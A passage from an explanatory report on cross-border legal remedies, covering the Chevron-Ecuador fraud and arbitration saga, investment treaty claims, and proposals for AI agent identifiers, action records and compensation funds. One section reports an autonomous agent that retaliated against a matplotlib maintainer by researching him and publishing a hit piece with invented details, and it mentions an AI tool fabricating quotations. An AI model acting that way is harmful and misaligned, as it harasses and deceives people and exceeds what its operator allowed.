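Higher courts in Ecuador upheld the judgment, but in 2013 the National Court of Justice cancelled the punitive damages, leaving $9.5 billion. Chevron had few assets in Ecuador besides its trademarks, so the residents had to try to collect the money abroad.

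### The fraud findings

In February 2011, Chevron sued the residents' American lawyer, Steven Donziger, and his associates in New York under RICO, a law against organised crime that also allows civil lawsuits. In March 2014, Judge Lewis Kaplan found that Donziger's team had secretly written most of a supposedly independent expert's report, drafted the judgment, and promised Zambrano $500,000 to sign it. He barred the defendants from enforcing the judgment in the United States or profiting from it. An appeals court upheld his ruling in 2016.

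Donziger denies the bribery. Alberto Guerra, the main witness to it, was a former Ecuadorian judge whom Chevron paid for evidence and supported financially, and he later admitted to the arbitrators that he had exaggerated parts of his story. But the evidence that the residents' team wrote the judgment does not depend on him, because passages in the judgment matched the team's internal documents, which nobody had filed in court. The arbitrators also concluded in 2018 that Zambrano had acted corruptly in return for a promised bribe, and that the residents' representatives had probably written the judgment.

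Chevron's conduct also drew criticism. One of its lawyers said the company would fight "until Hell freezes over" and then continue on the ice. The arbitrators acknowledged that Chevron might have brought the fraud case partly to bankrupt its opponents, deter similar lawsuits or take revenge. Donziger lost his licence to practise law and was convicted of contempt of court. Amnesty International asked President Biden to pardon him. *Lago Agrio* (2025), from Letters Blogatory, a lawyer's blog that followed the case for years, mentions that the blog had earlier criticised this request.

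Kaplan did not decide whether Texaco had harmed the residents. Their pollution claim may still be true, but the fraudulent judgment left them without a reliable ruling on it.

### Attempts to collect in Canada, Brazil and Argentina

In 2015 the Supreme Court of Canada let the residents begin an enforcement case in Ontario, holding that neither the debtor nor the original dispute needed a link with the province. The residents sought the assets of Chevron Canada, a subsidiary, but Ontario's Court of Appeal ruled in 2018 that the subsidiary was a separate company and was not liable for its parent's debt.

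In 2017, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice refused to recognise the judgment, mainly because neither the dispute nor the American parent company was sufficiently linked to Brazil. Argentine courts also refused, because they lacked jurisdiction over the parent. None of these courts needed to rely on the fraud finding.

### Chevron's award against Ecuador

Chevron started its treaty claim in 2009, before the judgment, relying partly on the 1995 settlement. In 2018 the arbitrators held that Ecuador had denied Chevron justice, because Ecuador's courts had upheld a corrupt judgment. They ordered Ecuador to make the judgment unenforceable and to compensate Chevron. The residents who held the judgment were not parties to the arbitration, so they had no vote in choosing the arbitrators and no right to argue their case.

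On 17 November 2025 the arbitrators awarded Chevron $180.4 million plus $40.4 million in interest, about $221 million in total. Ecuador then recalculated the damages and could not reproduce the result. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Decision on the Respondent's Request for Correction and Interpretation* (2026) explains that the arbitrators had made two mistakes when entering their conclusions into a spreadsheet. One mistake left in public relations and lobbying costs that they had meant to exclude. The correction reduced the principal to $175.7 million and the interest to $39.4 million, for a total of $215.1 million.

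The principal consists entirely of legal fees and related expenses. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Proceeding | Claimed | Awarded | Share awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit in Lago Agrio | 161.5 | 41.0 | 25% |
| Fraud lawsuit in New York | 323.2 | 32.9 | 10% |
| Enforcement case in Canada | 39.8 | 29.7 | 75% |
| Cases in Gibraltar | 38.4 | 25.5 | 66% |
| Recognition case in Brazil | 20.7 | 13.1 | 64% |
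| Enforcement cases in Argentina | 25.7 | 10.3 | 40% |
| Requests for evidence under section 1782 | 62.4 | 8.7 | 14% |
| Enforcement in Ecuador and planning for other countries | 29.7 | 14.5 | 49% |
| General defence, criminal cases, Dutch court cases and some arbitration costs | 92.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 793.9 | 175.7 | 22% |

The arbitrators compensated Chevron only for costs that followed from the 2011 judgment. They also deducted what Chevron would have spent defending itself in a fair trial, and disallowed the fees of most of its many American law firms. IISD reports that they allowed 15% of the costs of the fraud lawsuit. After other reductions, the final figure was about 10%.

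Governments and companies can both describe such a result as a victory. Reuters' *Ecuador to pay $221 million in Chevron case* (2025) reports that Chevron had sought $3.1 billion, which probably includes interest and compensation for non-financial harm. It also reports that Ecuador's state lawyer said the arbitrators had accepted that the claims were exaggerated. King & Spalding called the award one of the largest ever to treat legal fees as damages. Indigenous groups in the Amazon objected that it rewarded pollution, according to NationofChange's *Ecuador agrees to pay Chevron after tribunal ruling* (2025).

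Ecuador's government planned to pay at that point. By July 2026 it was looking for ways to avoid or reduce the payment but had few legal options, according to López (2026), *Las opciones de Ecuador contra Chevron* ("Ecuador's options against Chevron"). On 17 July Chevron asked a federal court in Washington to enforce the award under the New York Convention. In its petition, summarised in Transnational Dispute Management's *Chevron Corporation and Texaco Petroleum Company v Republic of Ecuador* (2026), Chevron points out that Dutch courts had upheld the arbitrators' six earlier awards. Alvear (2026), in *Chevron demanda a Ecuador en EE. UU. para cobrar un laudo arbitral* ("Chevron sues Ecuador in the US to collect an award"), gives the amount as $224.3 million, which probably includes interest since November.

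### How much the fraud explains

The $9.5 billion left uncollected and the $215 million awarded to Chevron both resulted largely from the fraud, so comparing them does not show that arbitration favours companies. Without the fraud, Chevron could hardly have shown that Ecuador denied it justice, and it would have had no costs of fighting a corrupt judgment to recover. The fraud finding also kept the plaintiffs from collecting in the United States, the best place to do so. An honest judgment would have had a fair chance in the American courts, because Chevron is based there and had accepted Ecuador's jurisdiction to escape the New York lawsuit.

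Even if the Ecuadorian judgment had been obtained honestly, it would probably still have been unenforceable in Canada, Brazil and Argentina. Courts there objected that Chevron itself had no link to the country or refused to let its creditors take a subsidiary's assets. Someone who won a judgment against an AI developer would face the same obstacle if only the developer's subsidiaries had money in the country where they tried to collect.

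If Chevron had bribed the judge and the residents had lost, the residents could have appealed within Ecuador and then complained to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. They could not have taken Ecuador to arbitration under an investment treaty, because they were not foreign investors, so they could not have won an award enforceable around the world. They did complain to the Commission in 2012, arguing that the relief Chevron wanted would violate their rights, but the arbitration continued for 13 more years.

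Neither side got a quick result. Chevron took 16 years to win compensation and spent several times what it won. IISD suggests that the law firms may be the only ones who gained.

### Claims by technology companies

On 20 December 2019, Colombia's competition authority, acting as a court, ordered Uber to stop offering its platform there and told telecoms companies to block it. Ten days later, Uber threatened to sue the government in its *Notice of Dispute under the United States-Colombia Trade Promotion Agreement* (2019). Uber alleged discrimination, because local and other foreign platforms could continue operating, and called the blocking order censorship. It listed its Colombian subsidiary, its trademarks, and its contracts with riders and drivers among its protected investments.

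Reuters' *Uber ready to take dispute with Colombia to international arbitration* reports that Uber put its loss at more than $250 million. Uber left Colombia at the end of January 2020 but returned within weeks with a different business model. That June a court in Bogotá overturned the order because the original complaint came too late. Uber does not appear to have started an arbitration, so nobody has ruled on its treaty arguments.

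Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, did start an investment arbitration against Sweden. In October 2020 Sweden's telecoms regulator barred Huawei and ZTE equipment from new 5G networks and told operators to remove what they already had by January 2025. Huawei lost in a Swedish court before it started the arbitration. The Jordan Times' *Swedish court confirms Huawei 5G ban* quotes the judge as saying that only the security police and the military have the full picture of threats to Sweden.

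The company then claimed SEK 5.2 billion (about $569 million) under a 1982 treaty between China and Sweden, according to UNCTAD's *Sweden*, a list of cases kept by the UN trade and development body. The company alleges discrimination, unfair treatment and indirect expropriation. The arbitrators heard the case in late 2024, and ICSID's *Huawei Technologies Co., Ltd. v. Kingdom of Sweden*, a procedural order, set 9 May 2025 as the deadline for the final written arguments. No award seems to be public.

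### What a developer of AI agents could challenge

Neither dispute concerned AI, but a developer could use the same arguments if a state banned its agent. It would need an investment in that state and a treaty between the state and its home country that protects such investments. If the American company that built the debt-collection agent had a subsidiary in Montevideo, and Uruguay banned the agent after the carpenter's complaint, the company could sue Uruguay under its 2005 investment treaty with the United States. The carpenter would not be a party, even if the arbitrators had to discuss whether the agent had harmed her.

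Companies that stay out of a country to avoid its regulators weaken their treaty claims. Clearview AI, which denied having an office or customers in France, and DeepSeek, which denied operating in Italy, would struggle to claim investments in those countries. A company that sells an agent through a website might still claim protection by using Uber's argument that contracts with users count as an investment, but many tribunals look for money committed over time and some risk in the country.

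A fine is harder to challenge than a ban if the regulator followed its usual procedure and treated local companies in the same way. Often there is also no treaty that allows a claim. The United States has treaties providing for investor-state arbitration with Poland and Lithuania, but not with the Netherlands, France or Italy. A multinational might be able to claim through a subsidiary in another country, though arbitrators may reject the claim if the company restructured only after the dispute arose.

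The developer would have to show much more than a wrong decision to challenge a court's compensation order. In *Loewen v United States* (2003), a Canadian funeral company complained about a Mississippi jury's award of $500 million to a local competitor. The arbitrators called the trial a disgrace but rejected the claim, partly because the company had settled without exhausting its appeals. Chevron succeeded with evidence that the judge was bribed and that one side wrote the judgment. If Ieva in Vilnius won compensation for her deleted photographs in an honest trial, and the AI developer merely disagreed with the court about causation, its claim should fail.

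### The right to regulate

Arbitrators usually award money, so a state that loses can keep its ban if it pays. Supporters of investment arbitration say it does not prevent states from regulating, and several recent results back this up. Mealey's *Tribunal Dismisses Wind Power Investors' 353M Euro Claim Against Germany* (2026) reports that arbitrators unanimously rejected a claim by Irish and German investors over new rules for wind power. In Law360's *Tribunal Finds Jurisdiction, Rejects German Investor's 90M Euro Claim Against China* (2026), the arbitrators said they were not a "municipal zoning" authority. Philip Morris lost to Uruguay in 2016 and had to pay part of the country's legal costs. The arbitrators in that case accepted that Uruguay's rules on cigarette packaging were a reasonable way to protect health.

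A claim's chances depend partly on the treaty's wording. Under the 2005 treaty between the United States and Uruguay, non-discriminatory rules protecting health or safety amount to indirect expropriation only in rare cases. The 1982 treaty that Huawei invokes has no explicit exception for national security, according to The Conversation's *How Chinese companies are challenging national security decisions*. The article still predicts that Huawei will find it hard to win, partly because of the security risks to 5G networks.

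Critics answer that the threat of a claim can discourage governments, especially poor ones, from acting, because even a successful defence costs millions. This effect is hard to measure, since governments rarely announce that they dropped a law for fear of arbitration. Large settlements also make threats more credible. According to UNCTAD, Germany paid the Swedish energy company Vattenfall €1.425 billion in 2021 over the country's withdrawal from nuclear power. But Germany's constitutional court had separately found that energy companies deserved some compensation, so the treaty was not the only reason to pay.

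Companies can also win compensation without a treaty. Xu (2026), in *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m*, reports that a Copenhagen court ordered Denmark to compensate a local operator for removing Huawei equipment, because the removal went beyond regulation. A treaty gives only foreign investors a second chance, before judges whom the state did not appoint alone.

### Submissions by outsiders and counterclaims by states

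People affected by an investment dispute can ask to submit written arguments. Under ICSID's rules, arbitrators consider whether they have a significant interest in the case and would contribute knowledge the parties lack. In April 2024 the European Commission asked to take part in Huawei's case against Sweden, according to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 6* (2024). Huawei opposed the request and Sweden supported it.

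An outsider to the arbitration cannot appeal, call witnesses or obtain compensation, and the arbitrators may refuse to hear from them. In 2011 the arbitrators in Chevron's case turned down a request from Fundación Pachamama, an Ecuadorian organisation, and IISD to make submissions on jurisdiction. Neither Chevron nor Ecuador wanted those submissions at that stage. If an AI developer sued Uruguay, the carpenter could ask to describe what the agent did to her, but she would have no right to be heard.

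A state can sometimes bring a counterclaim, which asks the arbitrators to make the investor pay for harm it caused. Burlington and Perenco, an American and a French-controlled oil company, had shared two oil blocks in the Ecuadorian Amazon. Both won claims against Ecuador for taking their investments, but the arbitrators also held them liable for environmental damage:

| Investor | Year of decision | Ecuador owed the investor | Investor owed Ecuador |
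|---|---|---|---|
| Burlington | 2017 | About $380 million | About $42 million |
| Perenco | 2019 | About $449 million | About $54 million |

These counterclaims succeeded, but many others fail because arbitrators often find that the treaty covers only investors' complaints. Burlington had expressly agreed that the arbitrators could decide Ecuador's claim. The money went to the government, which had no duty to give it to residents.

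Counterclaims would be a poor remedy for most harm caused by AI agents. A state can claim for polluted land or damage to its own computers, as Australia might have done over the Medicare portal, but the arbitrators could not award anything for the carpenter's lost orders unless national law let Uruguay claim on her behalf. Also, a state can counterclaim only if the developer sues first.

### Arbitration that harmed people can start

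The Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration, published in December 2019, set out procedures for disputes in which harmed people can be claimants. A group led by Bruno Simma, a former judge of the International Court of Justice, drafted them. They provide for public hearings, protection for witnesses at risk, and arbitrators with human rights expertise. They also treat the dispute as commercial, so that an award can be enforced under the New York Convention in countries that apply the Convention only to commercial matters.

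Arbitration requires the company's consent. A debt-collection firm that has already harmed a stranger has little reason to give it, so the firm would normally have to consent in advance. After the Rana Plaza factory collapse killed more than 1,100 people in Bangladesh in 2013, clothing brands signed a safety agreement with trade unions that included an arbitration clause. Two international union federations used the clause to bring cases against two brands. Both settled, one for $2.3 million. These cases predate the Hague Rules, but they show that the method can work if a company makes a binding promise before the dispute.

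The developer of the debt-collection agent could require every deployer to accept arbitration with strangers whom the agent harms. The carpenter could then claim against the Singapore firm without proving jurisdiction in Uruguay, and ask a Singapore court to enforce the award. She would still need to know about the clause and be able to pay the arbitrators and a lawyer. Unlike clauses that force consumers to arbitrate, this one would leave the choice to her.

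### National Contact Points

A complaint to a National Contact Point requires neither a treaty nor the company's consent. More than 50 governments have accepted the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, and each must run one of these offices to handle complaints about companies operating in or from its country. Anyone with a genuine interest in the matter can complain, usually for free. If the office decides that the complaint deserves attention, it offers mediation. If mediation fails or the company refuses it, the office publishes a final statement, in which it may make recommendations and sometimes states whether the company breached the guidelines.

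In 2013 Privacy International and other groups complained to the British office that Gamma International had supplied spyware that Bahrain used against activists. The office could not confirm that Gamma had supplied it, but found in a 2015 statement that the company had not done enough to check the human rights risks of its business. It could not order Gamma to compensate the activists.

The guidelines have covered technology more explicitly since their 2023 revision, and their chapters on human rights and consumers apply whatever software a company uses. The carpenter could complain about the American developer, since Uruguay and the United States both take part. She could not use a contact point in Singapore, which has not accepted the guidelines. Mediation might get her a correction and some money, but if the developer refused to take part, she could expect at most a public statement.

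## Proposals for agent identity, action records and compensation funds

In February 2026 an AI agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. Shambaugh did not know who had deployed the agent, and courts, regulators and National Contact Points need the name of a person or organisation to act against. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed identifiers that would link an agent to its deployer, records that would let people check and undo what it did, and funds that would compensate victims when nobody else pays.

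### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Programmers submit changes to matplotlib through GitHub, a website for sharing code. The project requires a human who understands the code to take part in every contribution. An account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed the proposal because it came from an AI agent. He had reserved the task for beginners who wanted to learn.

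In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) reports that an AI agent searched his past contributions and personal information, then published about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition. The post presented invented details as facts. The agent later apologised. Shambaugh published his account on 12 February, according to a programmer's blog (Willison, 2026). About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to its blog.

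The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers and connect to AI models of their choice. GitHub's public activity data showed that the account had worked for 59 hours without a break and published the attack eight hours in, which suggested that no human was typing. Six days after the attack, the operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator denied ordering the post or reading it in advance, and said that a typical instruction was "you respond, dont ask me".

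Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had only pretended to be an agent. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account went quiet. He could not verify the explanation he received, and he did not learn the operator's name. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator also deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, which probably held the best evidence of what had happened.

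In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), the Harvard law lecturer Jordi Weinstock compares agents to dogs and their wild relatives. The agent in this case had an owner who was hiding, but Weinstock classes it as a fox because, in his view, it had no owner to sue. An identifier might help find a hidden owner, but it would not help if the agent had no owner.

That same week, Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. Readers knew whom to hold responsible because the site and the reporter were named. Shambaugh recounts that the site withdrew the article and the reporter apologised within days.

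### Suing an unknown operator

According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an anonymous operator is still liable in principle because the law attributes an agent's actions to its owner. In the United States, a claimant can sue the operator as an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court for subpoenas that require other companies to hand over information about the operator.

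Uber used subpoenas to try to identify an unknown person who had obtained its drivers' data, in a case that did not involve AI. In *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. Doe I* (2015), a federal court in California required Uber to show that the defendant was a real person whom it could sue there, that it had already tried to identify him, that its claims could survive an early motion to dismiss, and that the subpoenas would probably help to identify him. The first subpoena, to GitHub, led to an internet address registered to Comcast, an internet provider, so Uber needed a second subpoena to learn whose address it was.

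Shambaugh would also have started with GitHub. Under GitHub's *Terms of Service*, a human must set up any account that software operates and is responsible for the account's actions. But GitHub requires only a working email address, not a real name. It discloses an account's email or internet address only in response to a subpoena, according to its *2019 Transparency Report* (2020). GitHub's *Guidelines for Legal Requests of User Data* adds that logs of internet addresses require a court order or search warrant, and that the company normally tells users about a request, which protects innocent users but also gives guilty ones time to delete records.

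Shambaugh wrote that finding the computer behind such an agent was impossible in practice. That was probably too pessimistic here, since the trail might have led to the company that rented out the server and then to its billing records. An operator who paid anonymously and hid the internet address could still have avoided being identified.

A defamation claim would have been difficult. American law protects opinions, which made up much of the post. California courts also require evidence for each element of a defamation claim before they unmask an anonymous critic. Shambaugh would have had to rely on the invented details and show that they damaged his reputation, and the case would probably have cost more than any compensation. He found clues about the operator's location but did not publish them because he did not want a witch hunt.

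A victim abroad faces more steps. GitHub sends foreign governments' requests to the US Department of Justice, which decides whether they meet American legal standards. A private claimant could use section 1782, the American procedure for obtaining evidence for a foreign lawsuit, and would then have to sue wherever the operator lives.

Research on redress mostly starts from cases where people have already identified someone to make demands of. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 disputes, all chosen because people had made demands of someone identifiable. It found that the outcome depended partly on whether people could trace the harm to someone.

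### What an agent identifier would contain

An agent identifier would work like a car's number plate. Strangers would see a code, and the organisation that issued it would know who was behind the agent. Kolt (2026), a law review article on regulating agents, lists visibility as one of three aims, alongside inclusivity and liability. Shambaugh wants the law to require identification and make operators liable, and wants platforms to enforce both.

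A useful identifier would have to record:

- which agent acted, and which organisation issued the identifier;
- who deployed the agent, and where to send a complaint;
- what the deployer allowed it to do, and until when;
- which earlier agent it came from, if someone copied it.

Unlike a car's number plate, an agent's identifier has to account for copies and versions. AI Frontiers, a newsletter on AI policy, points out that people can copy an agent, split it into versions or merge it with another, and that an agent may exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. An identifier that covered only the original would not help trace a decision made by one of its copies.

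If the debt-collection agent had carried an ID, its email would have included a code. The carpenter's customers could have forwarded the email to her, and she could have looked up the code on the issuer's website to find the name of the firm in Singapore. That would have completed the first two steps of her claim, learning that an agent had acted and finding who answers for it, but none of the later ones.

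### Who would issue identifiers

Governments, industry bodies or the companies that supply agents could issue the codes. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026. Paubox's *Senate bill would create FTC vetted registry for AI agent providers* (2026) reports that suppliers would have to link each agent to the identity of its human operator. The FTC would approve independent bodies to check the suppliers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a certified supplier would be presumed to comply with the law, but an opponent could rebut that presumption.

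Senator Warner's bill would require platforms with more than 50 million monthly customers to let users choose an outside agent. Redress is not its main purpose, and Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, discusses it as a way to limit the power of those platforms. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes a registry of companies that sell agent software, which would not include a person who downloads OpenClaw and runs it at home.

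Technical standards are also unfinished. NIST, the American standards agency, runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative that covers identity and authorisation, according to National Law Review. Warner's bill would require NIST to choose open standards for verifying an agent's identity, registration and actions, or to develop them where none exist. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets standards for the internet, are working on a way for automated software to sign its web requests cryptographically. Such a signature can prove which company's software made a request, but not which customer gave the instruction. The card networks' registration of shopping agents is the closest to a working scheme.

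### How operators avoid identifiers

GitHub's terms already made a human responsible for MJ Rathbun, but this did not help Shambaugh because GitHub did not verify who that human was. OpenClaw requires no registration, and a law against running unidentified agents would be hard to enforce because the software is already on hundreds of thousands of computers.

Weinstock suggests enforcing the rule when an agent tries to use a service. A bank's website could turn away any agent that doesn't carry identification naming its owner, and a shop might let such agents browse but not buy. This would give operators a reason to register, and it would work across borders because a bank in Portugal can turn away an agent run from anywhere. But it works only where somebody controls access. Anyone can send an email, so the carpenter's customers would still have received a warning from an unidentified agent.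 Agents can also pass as people. In the lawsuit over Perplexity's shopping agent, Amazon alleges that the agent did not identify itself properly when it visited Amazon's site.

An identifier can also point to the wrong person. The Casualty Actuarial Society describes a security failure on a website where agents read and acted on one another's posts. Anyone with an exposed key could edit those posts and so change what thousands of agents did. Each agent's identifier would lead to its deployer, who might know nothing about the intruder.

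When agents from several companies work together, each may have a valid identifier while nobody can tell which one caused the harm. Srinivasan (2026) argues that liability rules assume a single agent, and that lawmakers should require traceability across the whole chain before courts have to improvise. Weinstock worries about chains with thousands of layers and about forgotten agents that keep running. The identifier of a forgotten agent might lead to a company that closed years ago.

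### The privacy objection

If all of an agent's actions carried the same code, companies and governments could combine them into a detailed profile of the agent's user. Someone who uses an agent to contact a clinic, a lawyer and a political party may not want those messages linked. AI Frontiers therefore recommends collecting little data and setting clear rules on who may use it and for what. The design it describes came from workshop participants who wanted to tie agents to people without revealing those people's identities.

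One compromise is to give strangers a code that changes from site to site, and to let the issuer reveal the name only under a court order. In cross-border cases, someone must decide which countries' orders count. If an issuer in Singapore accepts only Singapore orders, the carpenter needs a lawyer there to find out whom she is suing. If it accepts orders from every country, a government could use the system to find critics living abroad. A partial solution is for the issuer to forward the carpenter's complaint to the firm and reveal the name only if the firm does not reply. The law could also require companies that deploy agents commercially to disclose their names from the start, because they have a much weaker claim to anonymity than private people.

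### Action records and reversible actions

Knowing who deployed an agent does not prove what it did. *When Agents Act Unwatched*, by Shi and DiFranzo (2026), proposes a record for each important action. The record would link the user's request to the permission the agent had, the rule it applied, the step it took, the data it touched and any check on the result. Each action would have its own number, and the people involved would see different parts of the record. The carpenter would see only the entry about her, the claimed reason for it, the responsible company and how to get the entry corrected. She would not need to see the Portuguese shop owner's original instruction.

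Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public documents about systems that act with reduced supervision. The set consisted of 46 research papers and 17 other texts, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks, and they recorded how clearly each document described certain functions:

| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 | 8 |
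| Record of its actions | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Pause before an important action | 6 | 40 | 17 |
| Independent check of the result | 4 | 36 | 23 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 | 23 |
| Way to contest an action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

The only document with a clear way to contest an action was a general paper on designing AI that people can challenge, not a description of an agent. These counts are not evidence that only two agents in 63 can undo their mistakes, because the documents were not a random sample, one person did the main coding, and companies may have safeguards they do not publish. But someone deciding whether to trust an agent, or trying to complain about one, has only the public information.

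The review did not count retrying a task as recovery, because repeating a wrong action can make things worse. Shi and DiFranzo propose that deployers decide in advance whether each type of action can be undone, paused or compensated for, and require stronger checks where none of these is possible. The debt-collection agent might add a name to the list at once, since someone can delete it, but hold any email to a stranger for a day or until an employee approves it. Requiring approval for every step would not work, because people soon click "yes" without reading.

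Who keeps an agent's records matters as much as what they contain. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun deleted its server, but Shambaugh could still reconstruct its 59 hours of work from GitHub's data, and he asked GitHub to preserve the account. Emails sent by an agent leave copies with the recipients, but edits to a private database may leave evidence only with the deployer. A record is also little help to victims who do not know that anything happened, as when OpenAI took nearly three months to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion. Keeping all records forever would create another privacy problem, so Shi and DiFranzo suggest limited storage periods, which the deployer would extend when a dispute begins.

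### Compensation funds

Even when there is a complete record of an agent's actions, its operator may be unable to pay compensation. Tran considers whether pooled funds and insurance could pay people harmed by AI across borders without first settling which company was at fault. She compares existing arrangements, including vaccine injury compensation, responses to financial crises and nuclear accident treaties. She identifies principles that might apply to AI, such as strict liability and shared funds, but does not design a fund because she doubts that rival governments would agree on one.

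Tran's comparison depends on how easily insurers can predict a risk. Where they can identify the victims and measure the loss, private insurance usually develops by itself. Some insurers are already testing policies for chatbot errors. Governments often have to step in when disasters are too large for insurers.

Compensation funds are a more modest model, already used when the wrongdoer is unknown. EU law requires each member state to have a body that compensates people injured by unidentified or uninsured vehicles. In Britain the Motor Insurers' Bureau does this with money from motor insurers. A similar fund could pay the carpenter if nobody could trace the agent, and then recover the money if the deployer was found. Such a fund would have done little for Shambaugh, who needed the false statements corrected and the agent stopped.

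### How nuclear treaties divide the cost

The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 are the foundation of international law on compensation for nuclear accidents. Later agreements raised the amounts and linked the two systems.

The operator of a nuclear plant is strictly liable, and victims cannot sue the plant's suppliers, an arrangement lawyers call channelling. This simplifies claims, and it also protected American reactor exporters, which did not want to be sued abroad. The operator must hold insurance or other funds, and under the Vienna Convention the state where the plant is located covers any shortfall up to the limit on liability.

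Unlike a nuclear operator, the operator of MJ Rathbun had no licence, fixed site or insurer, and did not give a name. Channelling liability to the model's developer would be easier for commercial agents, since nearly all run on models from three companies. But MJ Rathbun's operator used models from several companies, and a developer may have no influence over how someone sets up the agent. If the developer paid for everything, the Singapore firm would have less reason to check its own debt records. Victims would probably do better if the deployer paid first and the developer paid only when the deployer could not be found or had no money.

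Under the nuclear liability treaties, usually only the courts of the country where the accident happened can hear claims, and other member states must enforce their judgments without reopening the merits. This avoids years of argument over jurisdiction. The treaties did not cover the Fukushima accident of 2011, and American sailors who had joined the relief effort sued the plant's operator in California. An appeals court did not agree until 2020 that the case belonged in Japan.

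An agent's mistake has no single location comparable to a reactor site. In the Medicare incident, the agent's developer was in California and the portal was in Australia. A treaty on AI agents could give jurisdiction to courts in the victim's home country, the solution Fossati prefers for defective AI products. That would suit the carpenter, but deployers could be sued in every country their agents can reach. They would probably demand a limit on liability in return.

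The Vienna Convention originally let states limit a nuclear operator's liability to as little as $5 million per accident, in 1963 dollars. A 1997 protocol raised that minimum, for states that accept it, to 300 million special drawing rights, the IMF's unit of account (roughly $400 million). Since 2022, operators under the revised Paris Convention have been liable for at least €700 million, and a supplementary treaty adds public money to bring the total to €1.5 billion. Fukushima's operator has paid more than ¥10 trillion (over $60 billion) in compensation, far more than any of these limits.

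Limits on payouts make a risk easier to insure. But most losses caused by agents are likely to be small, like the carpenter's two lost orders, and the difficulty is the cost of handling each claim. A fund could pay fixed sums for common losses, much as airlines pay set amounts for long delays under EU rules. In a large incident, such as a faulty update that makes an agent delete ten thousand people's files, a limit per incident would leave each person a small share, while a limit per person could leave the fund without enough money.

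### Objections to a fund

The most immediate objection to compensation funds is their cost. Somebody has to check that an agent caused each loss, or people will blame agents for ordinary mistakes, and checking may cost more than the claim. Insurers also have little experience to base contributions on, and if contributions fell short, taxpayers might have to cover the rest. Tran questions whether public money should support private AI companies when their products, unlike vaccines, do not clearly benefit the public. That objection would be much weaker if the companies paid for the funds through a levy.

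Companies that finance a fund may gain control of it. They might press for narrow rules, or accept a small levy in return for immunity from lawsuits, as suppliers won immunity under the nuclear treaties. Government control does not guarantee generous payments either. The American programme for injuries from COVID-19 vaccines received more than 13,000 claims and, by 2025, had paid only a few dozen. Claimants could not appeal to a court. A fund for harm caused by AI agents would need independent reviewers and a right of appeal.

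A fund can also make companies less careful, because everyone shares the cost of one company's mistakes. Requiring larger contributions from companies with worse records of harm would reduce this effect, as would letting the fund recover payments from careless deployers. American nuclear operators have another reason to watch one another, because they must all contribute to a shared pool if the damage from an accident exceeds the responsible plant's insurance. This works for fewer than a hundred reactors under one regulator, but a developer in California has no comparable way to supervise thousands of deployers abroad.

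### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires states to make remedies available under their own law, but it does not create a fund or a court.

Article 14 requires states to provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI systems, as far as their other international obligations require such remedies and their legal systems allow them. States must ensure that organisations document systems that could significantly affect human rights, that affected people can get enough information to contest decisions, and that people can complain to an authority. Article 15 requires procedural safeguards for people whose rights an AI system significantly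 affects. It also asks states to try to ensure that people know when they are dealing with AI. In the debt-collection case, the customers who received the email would get that notice, while the carpenter would depend on Article 14 for information.

The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan had all signed by early 2025, but it had not taken effect by the end of that year. It will bind only those that have ratified it, so anyone who wants to rely on it can check the Council of Europe's list to see whether their country has done so.

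Companies cannot ratify treaties, and Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance* notes that international law does not bind them directly, but a state can pass a law that does. The convention's duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a state may either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks. The convention also excludes most research on systems not yet available for use, unless tests could interfere with human rights.

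If Portugal ratified the convention, the carpenter could complain to whatever authority Portugal had chosen, and cite the convention if that authority gave her no effective way to contest the listing. She could not sue the shop owner for breaching the convention. The firm in Singapore would have no duties under the convention unless a ratifying state passed a law that applied to the firm.
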